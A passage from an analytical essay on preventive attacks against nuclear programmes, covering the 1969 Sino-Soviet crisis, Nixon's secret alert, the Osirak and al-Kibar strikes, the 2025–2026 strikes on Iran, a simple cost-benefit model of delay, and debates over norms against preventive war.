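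Zhou Enlai wrote to Mao on 3 April that the Soviets were making "an empty show of strength". In May China offered to talk, but only if Moscow first admitted that the old border treaties were "unequal", which Moscow had refused to do in 1964. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities. Even so, four senior Chinese marshals reported in July that a major Soviet attack was unlikely. On 13 August, Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, the western region where China tested its nuclear weapons.

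### A question over lunch

Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer under diplomatic cover at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman was surprised. He said he could not predict exactly what Washington would do, but that it would be very concerned about a major conflict and would want to keep out of it.

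American officials called the attack that Davydov had described "pre-emptive", but it would have been preventive, since nobody thought China was about to launch its missiles. The Soviet Union was threatening China's nuclear plants to get talks about the border. It was not demanding that China stop its nuclear work, as Harriman's scheme of 1963 would have done.

Soviet officials also sounded out the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe about an attack on China's nuclear programme. He did not mention Davydov's question. American newspapers carried the story the next day.

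### How Beijing came to believe the threat

Gerson argues that Helms's disclosure changed Chinese minds more than anything else. Moscow lost nothing by making radio broadcasts, but a government that discusses a specific attack with foreigners will look weak if it then does nothing. The Chinese could also reason that Washington would not have publicised the Soviet questions unless it took them seriously. On 27 August the Chinese leadership put Zhou in charge of preparing mass evacuations and told city residents to dig air-raid shelters. The next day it ordered a general mobilisation in the border provinces.

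These dates do not fit Gerson's argument well. Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington, so Chinese leaders probably issued the first order before they could have heard what Helms said. They already had other reasons for alarm. A Chinese statement of 26 June had cited an American newspaper report of Soviet soundings in Washington, and the Xinjiang ambush had surprised Mao. Mobilisation also helped the government restore order among workers and students after three years of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his opponents at home. Helms probably strengthened an existing fear. Gerson's larger claim, that the Chinese first dismissed the Soviet hints and later believed them, is still well supported.

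In early September Kosygin attended the funeral of Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, in Hanoi, and asked through his hosts for a meeting with the Chinese. Mao took several days to agree. By then Kosygin had reached Soviet Central Asia on his way home and had to divert to Beijing. Henry Kissinger sent President Nixon a CIA analysis of the trip with his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The analysts doubted that a premier would make such a humiliating detour to deliver an ultimatum, which an official in Moscow could have handed to the Chinese embassy. They thought Kosygin wanted to tell the Chinese that no devastating attack was imminent, but that more trouble on the border would bring a strong reaction.

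Zhou Enlai met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September 1969 and asked about the rumours of an attack. He said the Soviets must know how limited China's nuclear capability was, but that if they destroyed its nuclear bases, China "would consider itself at war" and "would fight to the bitter end". The two governments later agreed to open border talks in Beijing on 20 October. China stopped insisting that Moscow first call the old treaties unequal, and the CIA concluded that Beijing had "flinched".

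Gerson calls this a rare case of successful nuclear compellence, but the success was small. China gave up no territory or weapons, and a final border agreement took decades. Moscow demanded only that China negotiate, which was easy to do. The same threats might well have failed if Moscow had asked China to dismantle its arsenal.

### The sneak attack that never came

The agreement to talk frightened the Chinese leaders further. They studied the minutes of the airport meeting and noticed that Kosygin had never specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in the *London Evening News* that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at China's nuclear facilities. He added that if Moscow attacked the test site at Lop Nur, the world would learn of it only afterwards. Mao and Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor,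 began to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise attack.

Lin Biao expected a Soviet attack on 1 October, China's national day. He had obstacles placed on airport runways and proposed emptying a reservoir near Beijing in case the Soviets blew up the dam. Zhou Enlai objected that the water would flood dozens of communities downstream. When the day passed quietly, the leaders decided the attack must still be coming. They now feared the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators might be carrying nuclear weapons.

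Mao left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou, so that a single bomb could not kill the whole leadership. On 18 October Lin ordered the armed forces to disperse their heavy weapons and told the Second Artillery, China's missile force, to prepare to launch. He ordered this alert without Mao's approval, although he insisted that only Mao could order a launch. This was the only time China is known to have put its nuclear weapons on full alert. Lin's order also covered a type of missile that was not yet operational, so he apparently did not know exactly what weapons he had.

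A Soviet officer who detected these preparations could have taken them for the start of an attack and urged Moscow to strike first, as Schelling had feared. A nervous missile crew could also have made a mistake. One of Lin's aides warned that "even a single shot could start a world war".

Gerson concludes that a threat has to frighten the other side to work, but that too much fear can make leaders behave dangerously. A threat meant to compel also needs a believable promise that compliance will bring safety. Kosygin assured Zhou that the Soviet Union did not want war, but the Chinese did not trust a general assurance from a government that had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. Even after doing what Moscow asked, they still expected to be attacked, and Lin stayed awake until the negotiators' plane had landed.

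### Did Moscow mean it?

Soviet records of the crisis are still hard to access, so historians rely heavily on memoirs. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who defected in 1978, wrote that Andrei Grechko, the Soviet defence minister, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to remove the Chinese threat "once and for all". According to Shevchenko, Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, objected that a massive attack would mean world war, and that a few bombs would "hardly annihilate" so large a country and the Chinese would go on fighting.

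Shevchenko is an imperfect witness. Burr points out that he seems much less hawkish in his memoir than in an American record of a September 1969 conversation. In it, he told a US diplomat that the Chinese were wrong to think Moscow would not use powerful nuclear weapons. He may have been expressing his own view or helping to spread the threat.

American officials disagreed about how likely a Soviet attack was. According to an intelligence estimate of 12 August, there was "some chance" of a strike on China's nuclear and missile facilities. Allen Whiting, by then a professor, had come close to predicting the date of China's first nuclear test in 1964. He was more worried, and told Kissinger that Soviet deployments suggested an attack was becoming more likely. The State Department put the chances at "substantially less than fifty-fifty" and doubted that someone as junior as Davydov would know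 of any decision. Its analysts thought that Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China would rebuild, and that a long war might follow. Robert Johnson had made the first two points when he argued against an American attack.

Kissinger disagreed with the State Department. "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly," he wrote, though he added that this did not mean they intended to attack. In late August American intelligence had noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can be a sign of a coming attack.

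Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, but some evidence that it considered a conventional one more seriously. Soviet behaviour supports him, since leaders planning a surprise attack would have had little reason to hint at it for six months while repeatedly proposing talks. But bomber crews that rehearse an attack to frighten a rival can also carry it out. The threat was probably meant to coerce China, and Soviet leaders may not have decided what they would do if it failed. The Chinese could not have told from what they could observe whether an attack would follow.

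### What Washington wanted

William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote on 28 August that a limited Sino-Soviet war would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Academic consultants to the State Department thought that a Soviet attack would strengthen Mao and destabilise Asia and Europe, and warned against "any whiff of collusion" with Moscow. Kissinger shared the concern about collusion. He suspected that the Soviets were asking their questions partly to make the Chinese think that Washington was complicit in the plan.

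The administration settled on public neutrality. Kissinger said in November that supporting China "would be practically to declare war on the USSR", while full support for Moscow might encourage it to attack. Within those limits he wanted to lean towards China, because Chinese diplomats were showing an interest in better relations. In October he had told Beijing, through the Pakistani government, that the United States was withdrawing its destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait. Soviet pressure had pushed China into talks with Moscow, but also gave it a strong reason to seek an understanding with the United States.

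### Nixon's secret alert

From 13 to 30 October 1969, while Chinese leaders were preparing for a Soviet attack, Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, including bombers, aircraft carriers and missile submarines around the world. The purpose of the alert is still disputed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, the State Department's historians could not settle the question even with full access to the classified record, but they set out two explanations.

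One explanation for the alert is that Nixon wanted to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make concessions. Burr and Kimball (2015) make this case at length. Nixon believed that adversaries would give way if they thought him capable of extreme action, an idea known as the "madman theory". He had warned North Vietnam of severe measures if it did not respond to his terms by 1 November. In October he dropped a plan to bomb the country and mine its ports, and Burr and Kimball argue that he ordered the alert instead.

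The other explanation for the alert is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet strike on China. The State Department's historians found intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering one. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China's nuclear facilities. He may have been referring to the alert, which he never mentioned directly. In an order published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to prepare for "a possible confrontation with the USSR", which fits either explanation.

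The Vietnam explanation is stronger. American ships shadowed Soviet merchant vessels bound for the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, which is hard to explain as an effort to protect China. Moscow and Beijing had also agreed to talk before the alert began. Nixon could have had both aims, but no known document shows that he did.

Whatever Nixon intended, Soviet leaders do not seem to have understood the message. The CIA reported on 27 October that it had seen no sign of acute Soviet concern. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained afterwards that he could not measure the operation's success because nobody had told him its objectives. If Wheeler did not know what the alert was for, Soviet leaders could hardly have worked out what Nixon wanted them to do. From 18 October the American and Chinese alerts overlapped, so the Soviet Union faced two nuclear powers on alert.

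### The story of the 130 cities

In April 2010 *Historical Reference*, a magazine belonging to the official *People's Daily*, published the Chinese writer Liu Chenshan's far more dramatic account of Nixon's role. In Liu's version, Kissinger told Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that Nixon had signed a secret order for nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and military bases. The order would take effect as soon as the Soviet Union launched its missiles at China. O'Neill's *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack* reported the story in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*.

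Gerson compared the claim with the American record and found nothing to support it. The only reference he found to American nuclear forces was an interagency group's recommendation to raise their alert level if the Soviet Union attacked China with nuclear weapons. The same group wanted Washington to "do all possible to avoid involvement". On 29 September Kissinger asked Nixon only for a diplomatic statement deploring reports of a Soviet plan to strike. In November he said that siding with China would practically mean declaring war, which would be an odd remark if he had already threatened to destroy much of the Soviet Union on China's behalf.

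The White House hid the purpose of the October alert from its own generals, so the lack of a document is not conclusive. But Nixon would have been risking American cities for a government that the United States did not recognise. Liu's claim needs much better evidence before anyone relies on it.

### What a few weapons did for China

Robert Johnson forecast in 1963 that a nuclear-armed China would be cautious. China's ambush of Soviet border guards less than five years after its first nuclear test counts against that forecast. He was partly right, though, because he also expected China to make small military moves, and Mao tried to keep this one small. After the second battle, Mao reportedly told the army, "Do not fight anymore." The Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), on how the US Pacific Command saw China that year, describes Chinese "passiveness" on the border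 in the face of the Soviet build-up. But Mao misjudged how Moscow would react, and a misjudgment like that can lead a government into a nuclear crisis even if it did not mean to take a large risk.

Gerson thinks that China's nuclear weapons had little to do with the ambush and made Mao neither bolder nor more careful. This is a reasonable inference, but too few Chinese documents are available to establish it. At least one Russian scholar has argued the opposite, that China attacked because it expected its bomb to prevent retaliation. Soviet leaders may have believed this too. If so, they may have answered a border ambush with nuclear threats because they misread its cause.

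The weapons were also a weak deterrent. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all vulnerable to a first strike. Mao told an Australian communist in November 1968 that "we cannot be counted as a nuclear country". China therefore threatened to answer a nuclear strike with a "people's war", a long conventional and guerrilla war fought by a population of 700 million. The prospect of such a war seems to have worried Soviet leaders more than the missiles did. Most Soviet military specialists did not expect any Chinese weapons to survive a first strike, but Shevchenko recalled that the Politburo was "terrified" of a mass invasion.

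In late September China exploded two nuclear devices within a week. Some scholars think it did so to warn Moscow, though Beijing did not announce the tests until October. According to State Department records, Kissinger told Nixon that the first test mattered as a sign of technical progress.

The missiles may still have helped deter a Soviet strike. American analysts listed the chance that a few would survive an attack among Moscow's reasons to hold back. China's enormous army had already worried American planners in 1963, but they had needed to find only the nuclear plants. By 1969 Soviet planners also had to find every missile, because any they missed might destroy a Soviet city.

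## How much time a strike on a weapons programme buys

When State Department analysts considered a Soviet attack on China in 1969, they expected the Chinese to rebuild whatever they lost. A country that loses its nuclear plants usually keeps its scientists, its designs and its reasons for wanting a bomb. Most strikes therefore delay a programme rather than end it, and a government considering one has to ask how many years it would gain and what it would do with them.

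### A calculation for delay

Let q be the chance that an attack works, D the number of years by which a successful attack delays the rival's bomb, v the value of each year of delay, and c the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. The attack pays when:

qDv > c

Robert Johnson thought an attack on China's plants might gain four or five years. If q is 0.7, v is 1 and c is 3, a delay of 4.5 years gives an expected gain of 3.15, which is slightly more than c, so the attack is just worthwhile. A delay of two years gives an expected gain of only 1.4, so the attack is not worthwhile. The break-even delay is about 4.3 years.

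An attack can also bring the bomb forward. A government that only wanted the option of building one may decide that it needs a bomb to prevent the next attack, and spend far more on getting it. If s is the chance of this and A the number of years by which the bomb comes sooner, the condition becomes:

(qD − sA)v > c

| Case | q | D | s | A | Gain | Cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
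| Long delay | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0 | – | 3.15 | 3 | yes |
| Short delay | 0.7 | 2 | 0 | – | 1.4 | 3 | no |
| Long delay, possible speed-up | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.55 | 3 | no |
| Second attack, on dispersed plants | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | – | 1.5 | 3 | no |

The margin in the first case is so thin that an expected speed-up of eight weeks would wipe it out.

D is the gap between the date the rival gets a bomb and the date it would have got one without the attack. It is hard to measure even years afterwards, because nobody can observe the second date. Destroying a plant gains no time if the rival would never have made a bomb there. A year's delay is worth more if the rival's government may fall in the meantime, or if a war is coming in which the rival might use the bomb.

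### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of two French-built reactors at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had started operating. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the attack had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), argues that the attack caused no substantial delay and may have hastened the programme.

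He begins with the reactor. Iraq had asked France for a type that could have produced plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France sold it a research reactor much less suited to the purpose. Estimates of how much plutonium this reactor could produce varied enormously. Even the most compact bomb needs about 5 kilograms, and Iraqi designers might have needed more.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
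|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

These figures also assume that Iraq could have run the reactor to make plutonium without anyone stopping it. French technicians were always on site. To make enough for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, and they would have used noticeably more French fuel. Reiter expects France would have noticed and cut off the supply.

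Critics of the inspections, including former inspector Roger Richter, said that Iraq could keep inspectors out, as it had for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout those months and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. This is convincing for the early 1980s but less so for later years, because Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989 and might have waited for them to leave.

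After the raid, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while his staff worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their buildings.

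Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to make a bomb. Reiter thinks it an overstatement to date the weapons programme from 1981, citing a memoir by a former Iraqi scientist in which Saddam orders a nuclear weapon in December 1979. The memoir is doubtful evidence, because a former colleague of the scientist came to think that he exaggerated his experiences. But if Saddam did give that order, the raid expanded an existing effort rather than creating one, and A, the speed-up, was smaller than Braut-Hegghammer's account implies.

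Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait, after which inspectors dismantled the programme. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, argued that the raid only delayed Saddam, but by just enough to stop him from ever getting a weapon. Tamsett added that without Osirak, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved too hard for it.

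Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the slower route gives Tamsett some support. Reiter's best answer is that, besides the shortage of explosive material, Iraqi scientists in 1991 still had not solved several design problems common to uranium and plutonium bombs. If so, Iraq would have had no bomb that year even if Israel had not attacked the reactor.

The defenders also rely on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, which the Israeli planners could not have foreseen. At the time, his engineers had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas) and were planning a thousand. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that without the invasion they would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and, by 1997, enough for three more every year. The years after 1981 turned out to be valuable because Saddam started and lost a war before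 his engineers could produce that uranium.

### Syria, and the choice of targets

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, that it believed to be an unfinished reactor. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have tried to replace the building. A few years later Syria was in a civil war, and the Islamic State captured the area around the site. The strike looks more successful at stopping a bomb than the one on Osirak, but Syria's collapse makes it impossible to say how much of the delay the bombing caused.

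The difference between Iraq and Syria may lie in what each had left after the strike. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, suggests that the result depends on how far a programme has advanced. A country with little more than one imported reactor may find rebuilding too expensive and foreign suppliers unwilling to help. In countries partway to making their own nuclear material, the results are mixed. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have a career interest in doing so. Braut-Hegghammer placed Iran in this last group. It could make the material, but its leaders seemed not to have agreed to build a bomb, and she warned that an attack might lead them to build one sooner.

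She offered this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly. By her count, only three attacks up to 2011 were aimed narrowly at a nuclear programme: Osirak, al-Kibar, and the sabotage and bombing of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43. Others took place within larger wars, such as the Iran–Iraq War.

Researchers can learn more about motives by also counting the attacks that governments considered but dropped. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys both and finds that actual attacks are relatively rare. In an earlier statistical study covering 1941 to 2000, he and Sarah Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if it had recently fought the country concerned, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. All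 three make a rival's bomb look more dangerous and so raise v, the value of each year without it. They have no obvious bearing on D, so a government may be most eager to attack when an attack would gain it very little time.

### Iran: the strikes of June 2025

Iran had gone much further than Iraq or Syria. It had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. No other country without nuclear weapons had ever enriched uranium to that level. Sixty per cent is below weapons grade, but most of the work of enrichment is done by that point, and the agency estimates the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

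Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. President Donald Trump said that they had "obliterated" the programme, but within days an early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency found that they had set it back only a few months, according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back 'a few months'* (2025). A Pentagon spokesman said in July that the delay was probably closer to two years.

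The most useful estimate covers both before and after the strikes. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported in May 2026 that before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and that afterwards they thought it would take about nine months to a year. Using the midpoint of each range, the strikes added about six months.

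| Source | Date | Estimate | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | A few months | Setback to enrichment |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | Closer to two years | Setback to the programme |
| US intelligence agencies | 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | About six months | Time to a first bomb |
| Ben-Yishai | June 2026 | Three to five years | Setback to the programme |

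The last of these comes from *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, by the Israeli military commentator Ben-Yishai (2026), who was also judging the results of the 2026 war. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because rebuilding an enrichment industry with thousands of centrifuges could well take Iran several years, but it does not need an industry to make one bomb. Iran already has uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and could finish enriching it in a much smaller plant than those it lost. The bombing therefore did more to delay a large Iranian arsenal than a first weapon.

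Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor could produce any plutonium. Iran already had enriched uranium when its nuclear sites were bombed, and could move it. An American attack on China in September 1964 would have met the same difficulty as the strikes on Iran.

### The missing uranium

Nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is. The agency believes that about half was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but it has not been able to check. Its inspectors stopped work when the bombing began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw them all from Iran. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but on 20 November the agency's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

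In February 2026 the IAEA saw in commercial satellite pictures that vehicles were regularly coming and going at the tunnel entrance, and it asked for access. Iran answered that the attacks and the continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Under its guidelines, the agency should be able to detect within one month whether a country has diverted enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. It had told Iran as early as July 2025 that its check for such a diversion was overdue (IAEA 2026).

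Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Iran has since said that this plant also came under attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency admits that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether there is nuclear material inside.

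Inspectors had begun to lose track of Iran's programme before the attacks. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the agreement that gave them wider access, and since then they had not seen the workshops where it makes centrifuges. The day before the bombing, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. But until that week the agency had an estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, given to a tenth of a kilogram, and the figure for the 60 per cent stock was based almost entirely on direct checks. A year later it could not state the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts.

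The gap makes it hard to judge what the attackers gained. The delay could be much longer than six months if Iran's uranium is under rubble, but there may be hardly any delay if Iran has moved it to a hidden plant. The same uncertainty lowers q for the next attack, because the attackers would first have to find the material. Iraq's nuclear work also became harder to find after 1981, when it moved from a reactor where French technicians worked to sites that no inspector knew about.

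### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks between Washington and Tehran in Geneva. This war was much larger than the previous one but did less damage to the nuclear programme, because American aircraft concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, arms industry and leaders. Israel hit some nuclear targets. The agency's satellite pictures showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a wrecked structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station.

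Slattery and colleagues reported that, after two months, American intelligence had not changed its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. By that measure, the second war gained no time. Some analysts thought the attackers had run short of nuclear targets they could destroy easily and safely. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the programme, said the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. Officials were considering ground raids to fetch it.

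There are two reasons to think this measure is incomplete. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that Iran could no longer protect its nuclear sites from the air, so a later dash for a bomb would be easier to stop. In the formula, that raises q and lowers c for a future attack even if D is unchanged. Israel had also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. Albright said that although knowledge can't be bombed, "know-how certainly can be destroyed". If he is right, Iran might enrich its uranium on schedule but lack the people who could turn it into a working weapon. Robert Johnson had made a similar point about China's scientists in 1964.

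The war did far more harm than the strike on Osirak. Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and set off a global energy crisis. Reiter had warned in 2005 that an attack on Iran might disrupt the oil market. If a year without an Iranian bomb is worth 1, a guaranteed delay of six months is worth 0.5, and it is hard to see how the harm from a war on this scale could be that small. This calculation leaves out the attacking governments' other aims, such as weakening Iran's missile forces.

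A truce began on 7 April, and in June the two presidents signed a memorandum meant to end the war. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), American officials said the memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver. Dilution would have dealt with the stockpile the bombing had missed, and inspectors could have confirmed it. But Iran did not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and by September the fighting was escalating again. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site Trump had repeatedly threatened to bomb.

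In November the two governments were negotiating again, and Trump suggested that talks might avert another major round of fighting. Iran's security chief repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 11 November). Eight days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In the previous three months the inspectors had been able to visit only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

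By then a year and a half had passed since the first strikes, well over the nine months to a year that American intelligence thought Iran would need. Western governments were still complaining about missing uranium, not a bomb. The attacks may have done more damage than estimated, or fear of another attack may have held Iran back. Iran may also not have tried. American intelligence and the IAEA hold that it gave up work on a warhead in 2003, and the estimates only cover how fast it could build a bomb if it chose to. If it had no intention of building one, the attacks delayed nothing, and would affect the danger mainly by changing what Iranian leaders want. There is no good public evidence on whether they have. Braut-Hegghammer's warning that an attack could lead Iran to decide to build a bomb has so far not come true, but with inspectors shut out, such a decision might not be detected until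 late.

### What retaliation does to the calculation

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power had promised to fight for them. China also had no usable bomb before October 1964, but it had its army and its alliance with the Soviet Union.

A conventional army can be enough to deter a strike. When American officials debated striking North Korea in 1994, North Korean guns could reach Seoul, the South Korean capital. General Gary Luck said, "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south."

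An attack has to gain much more time if the victim might retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the first case in the table, the attack does as much harm as 3 years of delay would do good, and it has to gain about 4.3 years. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance that the victim responds with a nuclear attack, which would do as much harm as 100 years of delay would do good. The expected harm rises from 3 to 13, and the attack has to gain more than 18 years. That is longer than Barak's estimate of 15 years for Osirak, the highest anyone has made for these strikes.

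## Was preventive attack rejected on principle or on calculation?

American leaders often objected that an unprovoked attack would be wrong, which a comparison of years gained and harm suffered does not take into account. If they meant it, they would have turned down even an effective attack that did little harm; otherwise, they held back because the attacks they considered looked too harmful or too unlikely to work.

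A leader who calculates will attack if the condition for a strike, qDv > c, is met, meaning that the expected delay is worth more than the attack costs, whereas a leader who acts on principle will refuse even then. Both will refuse if the delay is worth less, so only cases in which an attack looked worth its cost can tell them apart.

A leader with no scruples may still expect allies, voters and neutral governments to punish an aggressor. If m is the harm from that punishment, the condition for attacking becomes qDv > c + m. In the earlier example of a long delay, qDv was 3.15 and c was 3, so an m of 0.2 would be enough to prevent the attack. The attacker can reduce m by hiding its role, sharing the blame or waiting for a provocation. Secrecy does not make a wrongful attack right, so a leader's interest in secrecy suggests that he was worried about punishment.

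### The norm against preventive war

The political scientist Scott Silverstone makes the fullest case that preventive attack was rejected on principle. Silverstone (2009), in *Chinese Attitudes on Preventive War and the "Preemption Doctrine"*, dates the norm against preventive war to the First World War. Before 1914 most statesmen treated war as a sovereign right. The Treaty of Versailles then condemned Germany as an aggressor, although German leaders had claimed to be defending themselves against Russia's growing power. Pearl Harbor and the Nuremberg trials strengthened the association between preventive war and crime. Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war, wrote in 1947 that the idea of an American preventive war on the Soviet Union was "worse than nonsense".

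Silverstone's best evidence comes from early 1955, during a crisis over islands that the Chinese Nationalists held in the Taiwan Strait. Eisenhower's military advisers and Dulles wanted to attack Chinese military facilities on the southern coast. Eisenhower answered that a country must often accept heavy military disadvantages "in order to avoid being in the position of being an aggressor". Because China had no nuclear weapons and the targets were limited, this refusal is stronger evidence of principle than his rejection of war with the Soviet Union. It is still not conclusive, because China had a Soviet ally and Eisenhower's phrase could mean being seen as an aggressor as easily as being one.

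### Robert Kennedy and Pearl Harbor

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and many of Kennedy's advisers favoured a surprise air strike. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, called this "Pearl Harbor in reverse" and said, "For 175 years we have not been that kind of country." According to the History News Network commentary that quotes these words, he turned the advisers from an air strike to a blockade. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, later said that the argument had changed his mind. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison false because the president had publicly warned Moscow against putting such missiles in Cuba.

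Robert Kennedy had not started from this position. On the first day of the crisis, White House tapes recorded him wondering whether the United States could find a pretext for war and "sink the *Maine* again or something". (The *Maine* was an American battleship whose explosion in Havana harbour helped to start the Spanish–American War of 1898.) McNamara's notes from 21 October show Robert Kennedy opposing an air strike because it would be a Pearl Harbor type of attack and because the Soviet response might lead to nuclear war. At the same meeting, General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would have carried out the strike, told the president that he could not promise to destroy every missile.

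Both objections were present, so nobody can say which one decided the matter. The moral objection applied only to an attack without warning. On 27 October, after the blockade had given Moscow a warning, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would remove the missiles if the Soviet Union did not. His moral argument helped give Khrushchev time to back down, but it did not commit the administration to leaving the missiles alone.

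### The nuclear taboo

Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, has studied a related restraint, the "nuclear taboo". She argues that American leaders decided against using nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War partly because they thought a civilised country did not do such things. In Silverstone's summary of her view, norms make some actions more likely and others less likely, but do not dictate what states do. T. V. Paul, who prefers the term "tradition" of non-use, puts more weight on leaders' concern for their reputation, which is part of m in the condition above.

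The taboo is against using nuclear weapons, not against starting a war. It is relevant to the proposals of 1950–1954 because a preventive war on the Soviet Union would have been nuclear. It may also explain why senior officials ignored the Joint Chiefs' suggestion to study a nuclear attack on China's plants, but it cannot explain why they also decided against a conventional attack.

### The case for calculation

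Marc Trachtenberg's essay *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007) challenges the idea that preventive thinking was foreign to American policy before President George W. Bush. Jost Dülffer, in the discussion of the essay by Jervis and colleagues, reports Trachtenberg's conclusion that Bush differed from earlier presidents mainly in embracing preventive thinking so openly. Dülffer himself thinks striking first had been only a secondary option before Bush.

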